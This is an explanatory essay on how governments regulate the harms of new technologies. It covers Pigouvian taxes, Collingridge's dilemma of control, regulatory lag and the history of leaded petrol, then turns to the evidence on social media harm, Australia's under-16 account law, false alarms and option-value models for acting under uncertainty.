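# Regulating the harms of new technologies: government speed and policymaking capacity

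## Externalities, regulatory lag and the dilemma of control

Governments regulate new technologies largely because those technologies can harm people who neither make nor buy them. Car exhaust produced smog over Los Angeles. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Both products had sold for decades before scientists worked out what they were doing to the air. Regulation then took more time, because officials had to decide whether to act, then write rules and make companies follow them. How quickly and how well a government does this depends partly on the technology and partly on its own policymaking capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information, money and legal authority it has to make and enforce sound rules.

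### The cost that the price leaves out

A negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it, and that those responsible do not pay. The classic account is in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), by the British economist Arthur Pigou. He compared an investor's return on an investment with the return to society. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer also harms strangers who have no practical way to claim compensation. For example, factory smoke dirties other people's washing and damages their buildings, and car owners wear out roads they did not pay for.

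A Pigouvian tax can close the gap between a product's private and social costs. Suppose a device costs $60 to make, competition holds its price at $60, and each one sold does $15 of damage to the neighbours. The private cost is $60 and the social cost is $75. A buyer who values the device at $65 gains $5 by buying it, but the neighbours lose $15, so society is $10 worse off. A tax of $15 raises the price to $75, and the buyer no longer buys it. If the tax reduces sales from 400 to 250, the damage falls from $6,000 to $3,750. Some damage remains, but everyone still buying values the device at $75 or more, which covers its full cost. Pigou's own example was the British duty on petrol and licence tax on cars, which paid for road repairs, though he thought these taxes applied the principle only partially.

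Some of the losses that follow an invention are not a reason to restrict it. Canal owners lost money to the railways, and town gasworks lost money to electric light, and some writers of Pigou's time wanted the newcomers held back for that reason. Pigou rejected the argument because what the old producers lose through lower prices, their customers gain. He also ranked scientific research and invention first among activities that benefit strangers who don't pay for them. A new technology can therefore bring benefits that its maker isn't paid for, along with harms that its maker doesn't have to compensate, and a rule that stops the technology also prevents those benefits.

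### The dilemma of control

The tax in the example works because somebody knows the damage is $15. The damage from a new technology is unknown, and use keeps growing while researchers try to measure it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes how an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, who expect and will defend them, while its harms tend to come late, unexpectedly, and to many people at once. By the time the harms are clear, workers have jobs in the industry, investors have money in it and customers have built habits around it.

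David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". He thought some technologies were more prone to this than others, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). The warning signs, all present in nuclear power, were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

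Collingridge also described how a technology can become entrenched without anyone intending it. Energy planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy. The forecast then looks correct, and the planners build again. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, and keeping several options open, because nobody could reliably foresee the harms.

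Uncertainty can weaken regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an analysis of fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how large a catch a fishery can sustain, everyone who profits from fishing has reason to press for the optimistic estimate, and governments tend to give way. Overfishing then occurs even where laws exist to prevent it.

The pacing problem is a related claim, that technology changes faster than the laws meant to govern it. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), but the complaint is much older. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) found that lawyers had made it about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer,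 2022) argues that the gap is widening in the United States because inventions now build on one another so quickly that a new problem reaches Congress before its members have understood the last one.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies, though people often treat them as the same thing. Passing laws faster would help with the pacing problem, since a slow government can fall behind even when everyone has understood the harm from the start. But a government that could pass a law overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to put in the law.

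### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag is the time between the start of a harm and the enforcement of a rule that reduces it. It has four stages, and a fifth begins when the technology or the evidence changes and the existing rule no longer fits.

| Stage | Begins with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The first harm | Evidence that officials accept |
| Deciding | That evidence | A choice to act or to leave things alone |
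| Rulemaking | The choice to act | A rule in force |
| Enforcing | The rule in force | Compliance, and less harm |
| Revising | New facts or a changed technology | An amended rule |

Different harms are delayed at different stages of regulation. Smog took a long time to identify because chemists first had to discover how sunlight turned exhaust into something more harmful. With climate change, the delay came in deciding to act. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they had confirmed that it could matter on a large scale two or three decades before it reached the policy agenda. Rulemaking adds further delay, in part because agency lawyers shape each draft around the lawsuits they expect. Rules are then easier to enforce against a few dozen nuclear plants than against millions of drivers looking at their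 phones.

Governments may neglect revision more than any other stage of regulation. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. Old rules can still be good ones, so these figures don't show how many needed changing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, did need attention. Congress wrote it in the 1980s, when few people used computers. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) recounts how federal courts disagreed for decades over whether the act made it a crime to use a computer in breach of its owner's policy. Under that broad reading, a person could commit a federal crime by embellishing a dating profile. The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in 2021, when it took up the law for the first time.

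### What growth does to the cost of delay

Delay costs more when the harm is growing. Suppose a technology does harm at a rate of h per year at the start, and that rate grows continuously at rate g. After t years the rate is h·e^(gt). Adding this up over a lag of L years gives the total harm:

total harm = h(e^(gL) − 1)/g

The table shows what happens when a government shortens a five-year lag to four.

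| Growth of the harm | Total over five years | Total over four years | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0h | 4.0h | 20% |
| Doubles every five years | 7.2h | 5.3h | 26% |
| Doubles every year | 44.7h | 21.6h | 52% |

These numbers are hypothetical and are based on the assumptions that growth stays steady and that the rule ends the harm completely on the day it takes effect. Real products eventually run out of new customers, and after that each year of delay adds about as much harm as the one before. But while a harm is doubling every year, the final year of the lag always accounts for at least half of the total. Shortening the lag by a year prevents that harm, whether the government saves the year in noticing the harm or in writing the rule.

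### Two ways to be wrong

A rule made quickly can still be a bad rule. A regulator can miss a harm by failing to restrict something harmful, or raise a false alarm by restricting something that is safe or worth its risks. The growth formula also applies to false alarms. If a technology's benefits would have doubled every year, most of the benefits lost to a mistaken ban are lost in the ban's last year. Dickinson adds that early rules can keep a technology tied to its first design and favour established companies that have lobbyists to influence the drafting.

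Dickinson borrows a description of the lawmaker's choice as one between "reckless action" and "paralysis". Those words describe how a government behaves, not whether its decision is right. A hasty rule sometimes addresses a real danger, and doing nothing is correct when a product is harmless. Given the same evidence, a regulator who requires less proof before acting will miss fewer harms but raise more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is the main reason a regulator's expertise matters as well as its speed. Economists have modeled the best time to act by weighing the damage done by waiting against the value of what a government learns in the meantime.

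### Does technology really run ahead of the law?

Some scholars reject the idea that law is in a race with technology. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, calls the pacing problem a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops independently of politics and culture and then reshapes society. Jones tested a version of this belief on the printing press, the camera, the computer, the drone and the internet. If a technology's features drove the law, the same sequence of disruption and legal response should have followed wherever it arrived, but the responses varied considerably between countries and periods. The University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* start from a similar position, that law and technology shape each other. Critics in the 1980s also accused Collingridge of technological determinism, and he replied that the story of a technology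 obviously included its institutions.

Whether a technology is new can be a political question. Jones describes a workshop in Washington in January 2016 at which industry representatives pointed out that ordinary cars could already park themselves and hold a steady speed. This implied that driverless cars were not new and so hardly needed new rules.

This objection seriously weakens the idea that governments can only react to new technologies. They pay for research, grant patents and build roads, so they have some influence over a technology well before anyone is hurt. Pigou thought that patents did little to increase the amount of invention but did steer it towards useful ends. In the early 1970s biologists halted some of the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger. The objection does much less to weaken the idea of lag, because years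 pass between a harm and a rule whether or not the technology had political origins, and people are harmed in the meantime.

Dickinson raises a different objection, that existing law often already covers the harms of new technologies. Fraud committed with new software is still fraud. When a chatbot makes a false and damaging statement about a real person, a court can apply ordinary defamation law, which requires that the defendant published the statement and was at fault, but not that a human wrote it. A telephone company in Georgia once faced liability for a misprint that made a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", vulgar. Dickinson concedes that some cases are harder, such as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and hits another vehicle, and no one can identify a design flaw. Courts could then presume carelessness, or make the manufacturer pay without proof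 of fault, as they have done with other products.

According to Bennett Moses, a new technology can create a need for special laws, leave people unsure how existing laws apply, make those laws cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for having them. Many complaints that the law has fallen behind, including the one in the chatbot case, are about uncertainty, which a court can often resolve. Most new products raise no legal problem, and she gives the electric can opener as an example.

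Liability works less well for the harms Pigou had in mind, for which compensation is hard to enforce. A million households with slightly higher laundry bills will not each sue a factory, and few of them could prove which chimney was responsible. Courts also generally wait for an injury before they act, and they can be slow. Dickinson reasonably presents the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a warning against writing laws for particular technologies, but the courts took more than thirty years to settle what the Act meant.

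### What survives of the claim

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that rich democracies have brought many technological dangers under reasonable control. This does not fit the broadest version of the pacing problem, in which law never catches up with technology. Regulators did best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists know how to measure. Governments eventually made cars clean, though only after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road. Nobody could calculate the risks of civil aviation and nuclear power precisely, but regulation succeeded there too because a small number of competent organisations ran them and nearly everyone agreed on the need for strict safeguards.

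The hardest cases involved previously unknown kinds of damage, such as the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer or the buildup of pesticides in animals. Scientists disagreed at first, companies with sales to protect joined the argument, and regulators sometimes lacked the legal power to respond. Regulators have also had difficulty with harms that depend on how people choose to use a product, such as a smartphone, and with loosely defined fields such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, where one name covers many activities with different risks. The article concludes that an unfamiliar mechanism of harm predicts delay better than an unfamiliar technology does. That seems right, but the article sorts the cases with their outcomes already known, and a regulator may not be able to tell which group a new product belongs to.

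Many people can also die before regulation catches up. The article cites estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls had tightened. Coal was an old technology by then, and people had long complained about its smoke. A late rule also helps only if the damage stops when the pollution does. The article counts the long pattern of delay and recovery as a success, provided that nature does not suddenly collapse in the meantime.

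## How the harms of a new technology are noticed and proved

A government usually restricts a product only after four steps. First, someone notices a sign of harm, such as several workers in one factory falling ill. Researchers then measure how many people are exposed to the product and how much of it they take in or use. Further studies test whether the product causes the illness or is only associated with it. Finally, enough experts and officials accept the findings for a regulator to defend a rule in court.

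| Step | Typical evidence | Who usually holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A cluster of illness, a run of complaints | Doctors, employers, the maker |
| Measurement | Blood tests, air samples, records of use | Public laboratories for pollution, the maker for software |
| Causal study | A comparison of users and non-users who are otherwise alike | Universities, often with the maker's money or data |
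| Agreement | Expert reviews, court rulings | Anyone, but only for results that someone has released |

Manufacturers gain from doubt about harm at every step, because most products stay on sale while scientists argue about them. Medicines are the main exception, because companies must test them before sale and report side effects afterwards. Governments tightened these rules after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Campaigners, rival companies and lawyers can also gain from alarm about a product.

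### Leaded petrol: what people knew in 1925

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, a kind of uneven burning that wastes power and damages engines. His team had other candidates, including ethanol. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* describes a complicated set of possibilities open to the team in the early 1920s, though most historians take the additive's success more or less for granted.

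The chemist William Mansfield Clark gave the first warning about tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, in October 1922, before it went on sale. He wrote to the US Public Health Service that early production had already caused several serious cases of lead poisoning, and that the additive threatened the wider public. Sales began early in 1923, according to the Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959), and a number of workers who made or mixed the additive then died. Five of them died in October 1924 at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, after hallucinations and convulsions. Sales stopped on 5 May 1925 at the suggestion of the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, who called a conference for 20 May.

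Everyone at the conference agreed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill, but they disagreed about whether exhaust from leaded petrol was dangerous. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said that petrol diluted the additive more than a thousand times, so it posed no danger to the public. Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease at Harvard, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought lead dust would build up in the streets and slowly poison people. Henderson predicted that this would happen so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed.

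The Surgeon General then appointed seven experts and asked them to report by 1 January if possible. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) submitted *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* on 17 January. They had examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and saw no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and asked for public money to continue the research. A few months of tests on adult men could not have revealed slow damage to children.

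### Forty years of company science

The lead and petrol companies paid for the follow-up studies, which Congress never funded. Much of their money went to Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati who was also medical adviser to the additive's main seller, the Ethyl Corporation. Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead from food and soil, that the body gets rid of it about as fast as it comes in, and that lead does no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). He promised that the companies would stop selling the additive if anyone showed that it was hurting the public.

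That offer put the burden of proof on people who had almost no data. Kehoe's laboratory produced most of the research, and the companies paying for it had little reason to look for harm in children. His precautions made the factories safer, and he took real measurements, but he was wrong about the natural level of lead in the body. He had tested villagers in rural Mexico, who lived far from any traffic but ate from lead-glazed pottery, and he took the lead he found in them as evidence that lead in the body was normal.

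In 1959 the Public Health Service agreed to let the maximum dose of the additive rise by about a third, still without the public research that Howell and colleagues had requested. By the early 1970s American cars were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

### Patterson's ice and Needleman's teeth

In the 1950s, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead isotopes to work out the age of the earth, but stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He built an extremely clean laboratory to keep it out, and realised that other scientists had mistaken contamination for natural lead. In 1965 he estimated that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He and his colleagues then showed that lead in Greenland's snow had risen steeply since the 1940s.

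Kehoe had treated typical lead levels as natural, and Patterson's measurements showed that they were not. A 2025 review, *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, puts the blood lead of pre-industrial people at 0.016 µg/dL. US authorities now recommend follow-up for a child at 3.5 µg/dL, more than two hundred times higher. Patterson lost research funding over his findings, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on lead in the air.

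His measurements showed that people were absorbing far too much lead, but not what it did to them. Children typically develop symptoms such as stomach pain and clumsiness at blood lead levels of 60 µg/dL or more, and *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts that officials once set the threshold for concern at 60. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, suspected damage well below that level. Blood mostly reflects recent exposure, so he collected baby teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 schoolchildren near Boston.

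In 1979 Needleman compared 58 children who had a lot of lead in their teeth with 100 who had little. None had symptoms of poisoning. After he adjusted for differences such as the mother's intelligence, the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests, and teachers who did not know the results rated children with more lead as more distractible. Before this study there was no convincing evidence that such low exposure reduced IQ, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*.

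The obvious objection was that poor families were exposed to more lead and also had many other disadvantages, and a study can adjust only for the disadvantages it has measured. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for lead companies accused Needleman of misconduct. University and federal inquiries found mistakes but no misconduct. By then the evidence no longer came only from his study of children's teeth, because a 1990 analysis had combined twelve later studies and reached the same conclusion. Researchers have since linked lead to lower reading and maths scores even in children with blood lead levels below 5 µg/dL.

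### The phase-out and what it was worth

American regulators began acting before Needleman published, partly to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers needed the converters to meet limits on other pollutants, but lead ruins them, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1974. It also ordered a gradual cut in leaded petrol on health grounds. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court sided with the EPA, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving that anyone had been hurt, which was the opposite of Kehoe's rule.

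A national health survey then provided evidence for stricter limits. Between 1976 and 1980, nearly 80% of children aged six months to five years had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood. Over the same period, the amount of lead sold in petrol fell by about half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, closely following the drop in sales. Industry had long said that petrol contributed little. In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, and the US banned leaded petrol for road use completely in 1996. Japan had become the first country with a full ban in 1986, and Algeria became the last in 2021 (Our World in Data), 98 years after leaded petrol was first sold.

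*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* summarises the best-known estimate of the damage, by McFarland and colleagues. They estimated that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or roughly 2.6 points each. They used blood surveys and petrol records to estimate how much lead each generation had in its blood as children, then multiplied by the IQ loss that earlier studies had linked to each extra microgram. The total therefore depends on the accuracy of those earlier studies. Blood tests also cannot show whether lead came from petrol or paint, so some of the loss may have had other sources.

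Shanghai provides more direct evidence of the benefits of removing lead from petrol. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that 57.8% of the city's children had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood in 1997, when the removal began. The share fell to 25.7% a year later and to 5.8% by 2006. There was no comparison city, and the same article gives an average that fell only from 8.5 to 6.5, which is hard to reconcile with more than half of children being above 10 unless the figures come from different years or samples. Both measures still show a clear decline, which matches the American data.

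The United Nations Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Its estimate of the money saved is less certain because it includes a fall in crime, and researchers still disagree about how much of that fall was due to lower lead exposure.

Industry money explains only part of the delay. In 1926 nobody had methods to measure very small amounts of lead reliably, and a loss of four IQ points can't be detected in any one child. But the Public Health Service had a written recommendation for long-term research for decades, and nobody outside the industry did that research on any significant scale.

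### Social media: plenty of signals, little agreement

Parents, teachers and teenagers have complained about social media for years, but exposure to it is harder to measure than exposure to lead. Any good laboratory can test blood for lead, whereas only the platforms have full records of what each teenager saw and for how long. Outside researchers mostly ask teenagers to estimate their own use, which people do badly.

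A UK government evidence review found that adolescents who spend more time on social media report poorer mental health. The correlation is small but consistent. Social media could be making teenagers unhappy, unhappy teenagers could be turning to social media, or something else, such as trouble at home, could lead to both.

Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm is established and is large enough to affect whole populations. They cite surveys of young people, parents, teachers and clinicians, as well as companies' internal documents and four kinds of academic study. The most direct evidence of cause comes from experiments and from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who uses a product.

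One of the best natural experiments comes from Facebook's early years, when the site opened to one American university after another. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at universities that already had Facebook with students at universities that did not have it yet. Where Facebook arrived, mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another). Those students were young adults using a simple website on a computer, so the effect on a thirteen-year-old using TikTok might be larger, or different in kind.

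Sceptics point to large surveys. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 American and British teenagers. They ran the analysis in thousands of ways, so that the result would not depend on a single choice of method, and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Critics replied that the figure combined social media with television and games. The World Happiness Report (2026), which includes the Haidt and Rausch chapter, also contains evidence against that chapter's argument. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from heavy to light social media use. These are correlations, however, and time spent on a phone may affect how much a girl feels she belongs.

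The dispute is partly about what counts as a small effect. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes an argument over an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would call trivial. If 10% of teenagers are above some threshold for depression, scores follow a bell curve, and social media raises everyone's score by 0.09 standard deviations, then about 11.7% will be above the threshold. That is 17 more depressed teenagers in every thousand. Leaded petrol lowered IQ by an average of 2.6 points, which is also less than a fifth of a standard deviation. An effect of this size is worth worrying about if it is real, but small enough for a modest flaw in a study to create or hide it.

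Experiments have not settled whether social media harms its users, because they usually take individuals off it for a few weeks while their friends stay on. Someone who leaves alone may miss out on plans and jokes, whereas a whole class that left together might not, so the experiments could understate the benefit of leaving. They could also overstate it, since participants know they have given up social media and may expect to feel better.

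### Who pays for the research on platforms

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. About 49% of the papers had at least one such author, but only 20% disclosed a link anywhere in the text. Of the papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. A third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor who also had ties.

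These figures show how common the ties are, but not whether they changed any results. A single joint paper with a Microsoft researcher counts as a tie. Papers on mental health were no more likely than average to have one. Papers on how platforms shape behaviour had fewer ties, while papers on users who share misinformation had more. This is consistent with the worry that company money leads researchers to study what users do wrong rather than how the product works, but companies may also share data more readily for some topics than others.

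Courts now also decide whether a technology has caused harm. WellBeing International notes that a jury recently found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of young users. American civil juries need only find that harm is more likely than not, and lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents that scientists would not otherwise see.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia acted without waiting for agreement. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The government's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share using such a platform,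 with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

Most children who kept their accounts did not need to find a way around the age checks. Half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23% to 33%, so the law may have made some of that use harder to see.

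*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design, comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups are otherwise almost identical, so if the law works, the younger group should use social media less. The study followed 408 adolescents and found no clear gap in use at age 16. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. But the researchers had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 15. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which is consistent with a modest effect.

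The most recent study also found little change in teenagers' social media use after Australia's under-16 ban. Researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, and 105 had kept or opened at least one account since the ban. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

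Australia's social media law has so far produced little evidence about whether social media harms teenagers. When the lead in American petrol fell by half, blood lead fell too, and researchers could observe the effects. In Australia, account-holding fell by a fifth but use fell by only about a twentieth, so there would have been little measurable improvement even if social media were very harmful. Better enforcement would make the law's effects easier to measure. The regulator has been investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. Barnes and colleagues and the regulator both scheduled twelve-month surveys for late 2026.

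### How often are early warnings wrong?

People who want governments to act on early warnings often cite leaded petrol, and other examples are easy to find. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, first published in 2001, describes fourteen hazards. Doctors reported injuries from radiation in 1896, the first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, and scientists warned about CFCs in 1974. In each case, years or decades passed before governments did enough.

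The agency chose these cases because the warnings turned out to be right, so they can show how delay happens but not how often warnings are right. The editors saw this problem and invited industry representatives to submit cases where precaution had proved unnecessary. They received no suitable examples, so the first volume had none.

The second volume, published in 2013, tried to fill the gap. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm. They found 88, most of them from four works. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists had later become highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist.

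Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms that a government had acted on. About a third were real risks. Acid rain, for example, damaged high-altitude forests, although critics had dismissed the danger. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on and cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

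The count supports a narrower claim, that critics of regulation had put together a poor list of examples. Four out of 88 is not the rate of false alarms among precautionary rules, because the 88 are cases that critics called false alarms rather than a sample of all such rules. About a third of the cases were also unsettled, and if all of those proved harmless and governments had acted on them, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33. Mobile phones were in that group, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between them and brain cancer.

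The definition also leaves out rules that are far too strict for a real but minor danger. Proof that a risk exists does not show that the rule against it was worth having. False alarms are harder to discover than missed harms. Once a government bans a product, people stop using it and researchers lose interest, so nobody may ever learn that it was safe.

The four confirmed cases are also an odd group, because the US government restricted something in only two of them. It labelled the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, and it was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. In the third case, it encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, but the disease did not return. In the fourth, in 1976, it set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after twelve soldiers fell ill and one died. Officials had reason for alarm because the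 virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. About 40 million people were vaccinated and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

Warnings that governments ignored are as useful as those they acted on for judging how seriously to take a new one. Hansen and Tickner leave out the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, because no regulator acted on them. Both warnings were wrong, and the regulators were right to wait.

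First warnings can often be wrong even when researchers are careful. In a made-up example, 50 of 1,000 new products are harmful. A study correctly flags 80% of the harmful products and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. A second team then tests every flagged product with the same accuracy.

| | Harmful products flagged | Harmless products flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
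| After one study | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| After two studies | 32 | about 10 | 77% |

Requiring a second study to confirm harm makes a warning far more reliable, but misses eight additional harmful products. The improvement depends on the two studies having different weaknesses. If both use the same flawed survey, or if one company chose the method for both, the second study improves reliability much less.

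### What shortens the wait

Routine monitoring saves the most time when it starts before anyone knows what to look for. The American survey that linked petrol to blood lead was a general health survey that was already taking blood from a national sample. Its successor still helps direct attention to the most exposed children, even as average blood lead falls. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lowered its reference value for children from 5 to 3.5 µg/dL, a level that only about one young child in forty exceeds. For social media, the UK government review recommends better measures of technology use in the large surveys that follow British families for years. It also recommends putting experiments and natural experiments first if ministers want causal evidence within two or three years.

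Reporting duties make it harder for a maker to withhold early signs of harm. Drug companies already have to pass on reports of side effects, and some governments now ask AI developers to report serious incidents. Regulators can also demand answers directly. In 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner published replies from eight platforms about users under 13, and many relied only on the age children typed in at sign-up (Medianet, 2025). Reports of side effects and incidents arrive quickly, but they cannot show how common a harm is. A rise in reports may reflect more injuries, more users or more publicity.

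Independent research needs money and data. Since October 2025, European Union rules have let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public, so these companies can no longer simply choose who sees it. Researchers can also run trials that don't depend on company records. Lightfoot and Lewer (2026) announced in *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s* that Born in Bradford, a research programme that has followed thousands of children in northern England, would launch a major trial in September 2026.

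Research can also be independent when industry pays for part of it, as long as industry does not choose the studies. The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, gets its core funding from the EPA and carmakers, and neither controls its findings. In the 1990s, companies attacked a Harvard study that linked fine soot to early death. They demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The institute arranged for an outside team to examine the data while keeping it confidential, and in 2000 the team reported that it had confirmed the original result.

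## When to act under uncertainty

Regulators often have to decide before researchers have finished work of this kind, with only a rough probability that a technology is harmful. They can restrict it, allow it, or put off the choice until they know more. Economists have modelled this decision since the 1970s, first for projects that destroy natural environments and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI). Their advice ranges from decades of delay to faster adoption. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether people can undo a mistake, and whether people can learn about harm by waiting or only by using the technology.

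### What waiting is worth

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Economists trace its use in environmental decisions to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

Suppose a new technology yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods but has a 0.3 probability of also doing harm worth 30 in each period. Benefits and harms count equally whenever they occur, and nobody can stop the harm once it has begun. Using the technology from the start has an expected value of 2, because the benefits total 20 and the expected harm is 0.3 × 60 = 18. Now suppose scientists will find out by the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful. A government that waits gives up the first period's benefits and then allows the technology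 only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is better, even though immediate use would do more good than harm on average.

A regulator who forgot that news was coming would wrongly start now, because starting now is worth 2 and starting a period later without knowing any more is worth 1. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the correction for this mistake as a notional tax on early development. Here the tax is 6, the difference between the value of waiting with news (7) and waiting without it (1). It also equals the 0.3 chance of avoiding a net loss multiplied by the loss of 20. The correction is never negative, but it is not always large enough to make waiting the better choice. If the probability of harm were 0.1, starting now would be worth 14 and waiting only 9.

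The answer also changes if the government can stop the harm as soon as it finds out. Immediate use is then worth 8, with an expected 1 from the first period and 7 from the second, when use continues only if the technology is safe. If people can learn of the harm only through use, they learn nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth 1. The table gives the highest probability of harm at which immediate use is still the best choice.

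| How people learn about the harm | They can stop it | They cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|
| With time, whether or not anyone uses the technology | 33% | 20% |
| Only through use | 50% | 33% |

A simple cost-benefit test that ignored learning would set the limit at 33% in all four cases. That limit is too lax when knowledge comes with time and the harm is permanent, and too strict when knowledge comes only from use and the harm can be stopped. In the second case, a first period that loses money on average can still be worthwhile for the information it provides.

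### Small trials

Society can usually learn from using a technology at less than full scale. In the example, suppose the harm is permanent and only use reveals it, but a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals it just as well. The trial is worth 6.5, compared with 2 for full use and 1 for waiting. If the technology proves harmful, the trial leaves society with only a tenth of the permanent damage that full use would cause. The trial's value falls steadily as its scale increases, to 4.5 at half scale.

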